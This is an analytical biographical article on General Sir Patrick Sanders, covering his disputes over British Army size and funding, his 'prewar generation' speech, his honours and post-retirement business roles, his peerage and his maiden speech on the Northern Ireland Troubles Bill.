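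This does not make him insincere, because each service chief is supposed to argue for his own service, and ministers then choose between them. He also kept his earlier ideas. In the river speech he called himself second to none as an advocate of digital transformation. Drones and electronic warfare were high on the Army's list of urgent needs, and he told the same arms fair in September 2023 that a "digital framework" would underpin the Army's renewal, according to the British Army's *Army chief sets out plan for next generation of war fighters*. But he did reverse his view of whether the number of regular soldiers mattered, and his new post explains this better than Ukraine does.

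### The dispute over size and money

Sanders inherited a plan, which he had helped to shape, to cut the regular Army by nearly 12 per cent, to 72,500, by 2025. (The ministry later rounded the target up to 73,000.) His "perverse" remark was the first public sign of a dispute. Its wording was cautious, since he asked for no particular number and accepted that the Army had to be affordable. But everyone in the hall knew that government policy was to shrink the Army.

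Wallace spoke at the same conference and agreed with much of what Sanders had said. He said the peace dividend was over and defence spending had to rise with the threat, and he called Sanders "the right leader at the right time". But he did not think numbers were the problem. He asked what use there was in "boasting about how many tanks or ships you have" without spares or ammunition for them. He accused Army leaders as well as politicians of protecting headline totals while letting everything that supported them decay. The government had added £24 billion to the defence budget and planned to spend over £43 billion on Army equipment in a decade, and Wallace wanted that money to go on things like electronic warfare and artillery with enough range to hit back.

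The ministers' best argument was that soldiers need pay, housing and pensions, so on a fixed budget each one leaves less money for shells. Sanders in effect answered that the budget should not be fixed, but that was for the Treasury to decide, not the CGS.

Military aid to Ukraine made the problem worse. In January 2023 Britain promised Ukraine 14 of its 227 Challenger 2 tanks and about thirty AS90 self-propelled guns. Sanders supported the donation, but told his soldiers it would leave the Army "temporarily weaker". Collins saw an opportunity to replace old equipment with something better. That spring the Army bought 14 Archer guns from Sweden, about half as many as it had given away.

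In June 2023 Sanders complained that the Army's armoured vehicles were like "rotary dial telephones in an iPhone age". He also said that Britain should not "hide behind the armies of other Nato contributors". The Times took the second remark as a criticism of Admiral Radakin, by then Chief of the Defence Staff. Radakin had argued that Britain need not give priority to tanks when allies such as Poland were buying so many (RUSI, *General Sir Patrick Sanders retiring from army after criticising cuts*, 2023). His argument is strong for an island with a large navy, but it fails if all the allies reason the same way.

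Days later, on 29 June, Sky News reported that Sanders would leave the following year and that interviews for his successor would start in July. Newsio's copy of the Sky report, *Head of the British Army expected to step down next year* (2023), cites a defence source who called him "not biddable" and compared his exit to Henry II's wish to be rid of Thomas Becket. The Guardian reported the same day that officials had feared he might resign over cuts, and that the interviews had already taken place. Other papers said ministers had forced him out.

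Radakin told the Commons Defence Committee that the claim that Sanders had been forced out was "nonsense", and Wallace called it "completely spurious". Both said Sanders had known from the start that he would serve two years, as Forces News' *'Nonsense' to claim head of Army has been forced out* reported. A CGS usually serves three years, but Sanders had already spent three years as a chief at Strategic Command. He left in June 2024, almost exactly two years after he started, which fits their account.

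Radakin argued that remarks made in 2023 could not have influenced Sanders's term, which was set in 2022. That is true of the original term, but the remarks could still have been a reason nobody gave him the extension that MPs had widely expected. When Tobias Ellwood, the committee's chair, asked about the extension, Radakin referred him to Wallace, according to The Independent's *Britain's military chief dismisses talk of rift with army head as 'nonsense'*. Sanders would not say whether he had wanted longer. He told Forces News that any time in the job was a privilege, and that "my watch is ended", a line from *Game of Thrones*.

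The government updated its defence plan in July 2023 and left the cut in place. Sanders had lost the argument about numbers.

### The "prewar generation" speech

On 24 January 2024, five months before he left the post, Sanders gave the speech for which he is best remembered. He told the International Armoured Vehicles conference in Twickenham that the British were a "prewar generation" who had to prepare for a possible war with Russia, and that this was "a whole-of-nation undertaking". He said Ukraine had shown that "regular armies start wars; citizen armies win them".

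Sanders gave one firm number, an Army of 120,000 within three years. That total included reservists and the strategic reserve, which consists mainly of former regulars whom the Army can recall. The Independent put the regular Army at 74,110, and the Army already had about 26,000 part-time reservists, so he needed roughly 20,000 more people rather than 46,000 more full-time soldiers. Many of the 20,000 could have been veterans whose addresses the Army had lost track of. He said that even 120,000 would not be enough, and that Britain should be ready to train and equip a "citizen army" to back them up.

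Many people misread this as a call for conscription. Naval Technology noted that The Telegraph had reported before the speech that Sanders did not favour conscription. The misreading was predictable, because he did not explain how a country could raise a citizen army for a major war without conscripting people, as Britain did in both world wars. He also praised allies in northern and eastern Europe for "laying the foundations for national mobilisation", and several of those countries, such as Finland and Estonia, have compulsory military service.

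Downing Street quickly ruled out conscription and said that service would remain voluntary, according to The Independent. The Guardian reported a month later that Sanders had received a dressing down because neither Downing Street nor the Ministry of Defence had agreed the speech. The phrase "prewar generation" is unlikely to have caused the offence on its own, since Grant Shapps, who had replaced Wallace as Defence Secretary, had said the week before that the world was moving "from a post-war to pre-war world". But Sanders's speech, unlike Shapps's, raised the question of whether voters' children would have to fight.

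On the day of the Guardian's report, Radakin (2024) welcomed public debate about defence in *Chatham House Security and Defence Conference 2024 keynote speech*. He also said that Britain was not on the cusp of war with Russia and that nobody in the ministry was talking about conscription in the traditional sense.

Sanders had good reason to raise the subject. RUSI's *NATO Societies Must be Ready for War*, a response to him, pointed out that NATO's armed forces had been preparing for war since 2022 but governments had paid much less attention to preparing the public. Ukraine had survived the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion partly because it could arm tens of thousands of volunteers and recall veterans of the fighting in Donbas. If a country waits until war starts to make lists, store rifles and find instructors, it will be too late.

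One argument against Sanders was that a war requiring Britain to mobilise its population looked unlikely when Russia could not take Kharkiv. Missiles or attacks on undersea cables seemed likelier threats to an island. A practical objection was that the Army was already failing to recruit enough people for its existing force and, by Sanders's own account, most of its equipment plan had no confirmed funding. His slogan about citizen armies was also too simple. Regular forces won the Falklands War and the 1991 Gulf War, and Ukraine's citizen army had stopped the Russians but not yet beaten them.

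In May 2024 Rishi Sunak, whose office had ruled out conscription in January, promised compulsory national service for 18-year-olds if the Conservatives won the general election, which they lost. Most would have done volunteer work at weekends, but up to 30,000 could have chosen to serve in the armed forces.

### The handover to Walker

In *My watch is ended*, a 2023 Forces News interview, Sanders said he wanted the Army's modernisation "locked in" to every party's manifesto. General Sir Roland Walker succeeded him on 15 June 2024, less than three weeks before the general election.

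Walker kept the same direction but measured progress by fighting power instead of headcount. At the RUSI conference in July 2024 he said he would double the Army's fighting power in three years and triple it by 2030, according to the British Army's *'Pulling the Future into the Present', RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2024* (2024). This suited a government with little money, because better sensors, drones and software could in theory raise fighting power without adding soldiers. Fighting power is also much harder to check than headcount. In September 2025 his deputy gave the target as doubling by 2030, according to *Speech at DSEI by Deputy Chief of the General Staff*. Either he misspoke or the target had been delayed by three years. The government's Strategic Defence Review had meanwhile called for an Army ten times more lethal by 2035.

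Much of what Sanders started has survived under other names. The Army now offers NATO a reserve corps built on the two divisions he reorganised in 2023. In June 2026, Walker (2026) argued in *Chief of the General Staff* that land power is the foundation of deterrence, as Sanders had from the same platform four years before. The 2025 review recommended an Army of at least 100,000 including reservists, 20,000 fewer than Sanders had wanted. It kept the regular Army at 73,000, with a small increase when there was money for it.

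## How was he honoured, and what has he done since leaving the Army?

Sanders earned the Distinguished Service Order (DSO) and the CBE for tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He received his knighthood and his American decoration later, when he held high rank.

| Honour | Date | Service cited | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSO | 25 July 2008 | Iraq, October 2007 to March 2008 | Leadership on operations |
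| CBE | 28 September 2012 | Afghanistan, October 2011 to March 2012 | Distinguished service; the third of five classes in the Order of the British Empire |
| KCB | New Year Honours, 2020 | No particular operation | Senior service; the second of three classes in the Order of the Bath, and the source of his "Sir" |
| Legion of Merit (Commander) | 11 March 2024 | Excellence in military service | An American award, given in this degree to foreign service chiefs |

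The London Gazette's notice for his DSO covers a period that began a month after his battalion left Basra Palace, which excludes the worst of the siege. The armed forces announce operational awards in lists that each cover about six months, so the dates are probably those of the list, not of the fighting that earned him the medal. Since 1993 the DSO has been awarded for leadership rather than bravery, which other decorations recognise.

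Sanders received his knighthood less than eight months after he became a full general. Officers of that rank usually receive one, so it is little evidence of what he had done at Strategic Command. Several earlier heads of the Army, including Lord Dannatt and Sir Peter Wall, rose to the top class of the same order, but Sanders did not. General Randy George, then head of the US Army, presented him with the Legion of Merit, which is partly a courtesy between allies.

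*Sanders, Patrick*, a page from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted his jobs after the Army, also lists an OBE for him, the class below CBE. People who rise within the order use only the letters of the higher class, so this may be an earlier award or a clerical error.

He also held several ceremonial posts, which did not involve commanding troops. He was colonel commandant of The Rifles from 2019 to 2023 and of the Honourable Artillery Company, a reserve regiment in the City of London, from January 2019 to May 2024. At the coronation in May 2023 he carried Queen Camilla's sceptre. He became honorary colonel of the Turks and Caicos Islands Regiment in March 2023 and of the Royal Gibraltar Regiment in 2025.

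### Retirement and new employers

Sanders handed over the Army on 15 June 2024 but remained in Crown service until 31 December. The restrictions on his business activities run for two years from the later date.

Departing senior officers must ask for advice before taking outside work, so that they do not sell official secrets or access to old colleagues. According to ACOBA, Sanders took up three roles in May 2025. He became non-executive chairman of Herminius, a strategic intelligence consultancy, and joined an advisory board at Samsons Group, the Pakistani company behind the Malam Jabba ski resort. He also launched a podcast with The Times, *The General & The Journalist*. In July he joined the board of the Maritime Humanitarian Aid Foundation. He is also Strategic Defence Adviser to the Spanish bank Santander. The bank's profile, *General Sir Patrick Sanders*, adds that he is patron of a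 British charity for Afghan veterans.

The job closest to his old one is with STARK, a German company that makes drones for NATO countries and their allies. The Civil Service Commission's *Strategic Advisor, STARK* (2025) records that the appointment became public in October 2025. STARK's two main products at the time were Virtus, a strike drone that is often destroyed in its own attack, and Minerva, AI software that lets one person control many drones and weapons from any manufacturer at once. Sanders had asked for similar technology in 2021.

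ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee's letter on the job, describes it as part-time and paid. Sanders would advise on political risks, markets outside Britain and the uses of unmanned systems, and would mentor board members. The committee saw little risk that the job was a reward for past favours, because STARK was founded as he was leaving and he had made no decisions about it. It was more concerned about his knowledge and contacts, because as CGS he had overseen the Army's requirements for small drones like STARK's, although he had no part in contracts with suppliers.

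The committee therefore set conditions. Until the end of 2026, Sanders may not lobby the British government for STARK, advise the company on the British defence market, or use his contacts in NATO and foreign governments to win business for it. He is also banned indefinitely from using privileged information. STARK wrote the conditions into his contract, which was useful because the committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice.

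According to the letter, there was also a gap of 12 months between his access to official information and the new job, which matches neither of his leaving dates. By September 2025 he had been out of the CGS post for 15 months and out of Crown service for less than nine months.

More importantly, the company's position has changed since the Ministry of Defence told the committee that it had no relationship with STARK. The company has opened a factory in Swindon, and Phil Lockwood, one of its managing directors, told the trade publication Resilience Media that its work for the British government supported both Britain's forces and Ukraine. The same article reported that STARK's drones had crashed at a demonstration in Kenya three weeks before the Swindon event.

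When Sanders says that Britain should buy more drones or military AI, he is recommending something sold by a company that pays him. His other two defence interests are less direct. Rearmament creates business for banks that lend to arms manufacturers, and a consultancy like Herminius gains when clients worry about world events. These interests don't show that money shaped his opinions, since he was praising drone swarms years before STARK existed, but they are a reason to check his claims about drones against people who don't profit from selling them.

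### His warnings since 2024

Sanders's most widely reported argument since leaving the Army came in July 2025, when he told The Telegraph that Britain had to be ready for a war with Russia by 2030. He thought that if the fighting in Ukraine stopped, Russia would be capable within months of a limited attack on a NATO country that Britain would have to help defend. He considered the Army too small to last beyond the first few months of an intense war.

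He also wanted Britain to protect its people at home. Finland has bomb shelters for most of its population, but Britain has almost nothing comparable. Sanders said he had discussed shelters with the government while serving, but that they had always seemed too expensive for a threat that did not feel close.

Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, had given a similar date a month earlier, telling an audience in London that Russia could be ready to use force against the alliance within five years. Both men were estimating Russia's capability, which is easier to judge than its intentions. The proposal for shelters is weaker, because fitting them into existing British cities would cost far more per person than it did in Finland, which built its own over decades by requiring them in large new buildings. Air defences might save more lives for the money, and the government's Strategic Defence Review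 had promised up to £1 billion for them in June 2025.

This interview came three months before the drone company STARK announced his appointment, and such a company gains little from shelters or extra infantry. He was continuing the argument he had made in January 2024 about a "prewar generation". A minister had contradicted him the same afternoon in 2024, but none did so this time.

### The peerage

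On 16 July 2026 the government announced that Sanders would become a life peer, a member of the House of Lords whose title his children cannot inherit. The Prime Minister's Office's *Political Peerages July 2026* (2026) lists him as one of the Conservative leader's three nominees. *Political Peerages July 2026 Citations* (2026) gives the official reasons as his military career and his current roles, including those with Herminius, Santander and STARK. His commercial interests were therefore public before he became a peer in September.

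Most retired service chiefs in the Lords sit as crossbenchers, who belong to no party. The July list had a separate section for crossbench nominees, and Sanders was not in it. A party leader's nominee normally sits with that party, although no law requires it. His two supporters at his introduction were Baroness Jenkin of Kennington, a Conservative, and Lord Richards of Herstmonceux, a crossbencher and former CGS and CDS whom Sanders thanked for his "generous mentorship".

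The nomination is a little surprising, because Sanders's public disputes over the size of the Army were all with Conservative ministers. By 2026 the Conservatives were in opposition, and a general who had complained about defence cuts was more useful to them.

A seat in the Lords also gives him a say on defence laws and lets him question ministers. The time-limited restrictions on his work for STARK end on 31 December 2026, but the House's own rule against paid lobbying has no end date.

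### The maiden speech and the Troubles Bill

Sanders made his maiden speech in the Lords on 2 December 2026, in the second reading debate on the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill. By convention, a maiden speech is short and avoids controversy. He warned the House that he could manage only to be short, a joke he borrowed from Baroness Manningham-Buller, the former head of MI5.

The bill would replace much of the 2023 Legacy Act, the last Conservative government's attempt to close the legal cases left over from the Troubles. The Act offered people conditional immunity from prosecution and stopped inquests. Bereaved families challenged it in court, and their case reached the Supreme Court. According to a minister's summary in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 19th May 2026* (2026), they argued that the Act undermined their rights under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects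 the right to life and obliges states to investigate killings properly. The courts found parts of the Act incompatible with the Convention.

Sanders focused his speech on what the state owes the people it sends to fight. Forces News reported that he listed "legal clarity in advance, fair, timely and finite accountability, and enduring good faith", and said the bill undermined that contract. He accepted that victims and their families deserve truth and justice, but said soldiers do too. "Human rights do not cease to apply when you put on a uniform," he told the House, adding that no soldier should face "endless legal jeopardy".

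His argument about delay is strong. A man in his seventies cannot reliably explain a shot he fired when he was 22, and if investigators have already questioned him twice, a third interview may punish him without revealing anything new. The process can be an ordeal even when it ends without a conviction, as it usually has. Between the peace agreement of 1998 and the bill's introduction in October 2025, the courts convicted one former soldier over a killing in the Troubles, and he received a suspended sentence.

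The demand for clarity in advance is harder to apply to this bill. The procedure for investigating old cases has kept changing, but Parliament is not rewriting the law on when a soldier could shoot.

"Finite" is the most difficult word in his list because British law sets no time limit on prosecuting murder. If Parliament set one for soldiers alone, a family's right to an answer would depend on who had fired. If it set one for everybody, IRA and loyalist killers would also benefit, which was the main objection to the 2023 law. "Finite" could also have a milder meaning, that the state should investigate each death properly once and then stop. The government says its bill does roughly that.

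Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, the minister who opened the debate, said the bill would end the "rinse-and-repeat" of calling veterans back over evidence they had already given. Investigators would have a legal duty not to repeat earlier work unless doing so was essential for finding answers. She also argued that the 2023 law would have given immunity to terrorists and had never protected veterans as promised, so blocking its replacement would risk "leaving veterans unprotected", according to 4ni's *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026). The Attorney General would get a new role in approving serious prosecutions, according to Forces News' *Troubles Bill clears Commons despite fresh warnings over protections for military veterans*.

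The case for victims rests on how long they have waited. In UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026), a statement made that April, the government acknowledged 28 years of unsuccessful attempts to deal with the legacy of the conflict. The Commission for Victims and Survivors, an official body that speaks for people harmed in the Troubles, sent MPs and peers a film of their accounts. It said in 4ni's *MPs And Peers Urged To Put Victims At The Centre* (2026) that many families still have unanswered questions and that the effects have reached their grandchildren. Not all of these families disagree with Sanders. Paramilitaries killed hundreds of soldiers, and many of the soldiers' relatives have never learned who was responsible and would also be left without answers if investigations ended.

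Some of the bill's supporters also wanted changes. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called it an improvement on the old law but asked for a more independent Legacy Commission, the body that would investigate the cases. The committee also sought better decisions about releasing sensitive information and a wider definition of a close relative (*NI Troubles Bill must improve to secure public support*, 2026).

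MPs had passed the bill by 330 votes to 178 in October, according to The Irish Times' *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict* (2026). It also passed its second reading in the Lords. The Conservative spokesman, Lord Caine, had proposed pausing it for a public consultation in Northern Ireland, which Baroness Ritchie called a "wrecking amendment", but the proposal was withdrawn. Forces News' *Troubles Bill progresses through Parliament as Conservative amendment withdrawn* reported that peers did agree to a Liberal Democrat motion of regret, a formal criticism that does not stop a bill. In it, they called for more measures to promote reconciliation and pointed out that the bill never defines when repeating an investigation is "essential".

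Sanders's demand for clarity applies most strongly to that gap. If investigators can decide for themselves what is essential, a veteran still cannot know whether his last interview was the final one. The bill now goes to line-by-line scrutiny, where Sanders and other peers can propose a definition of "essential".
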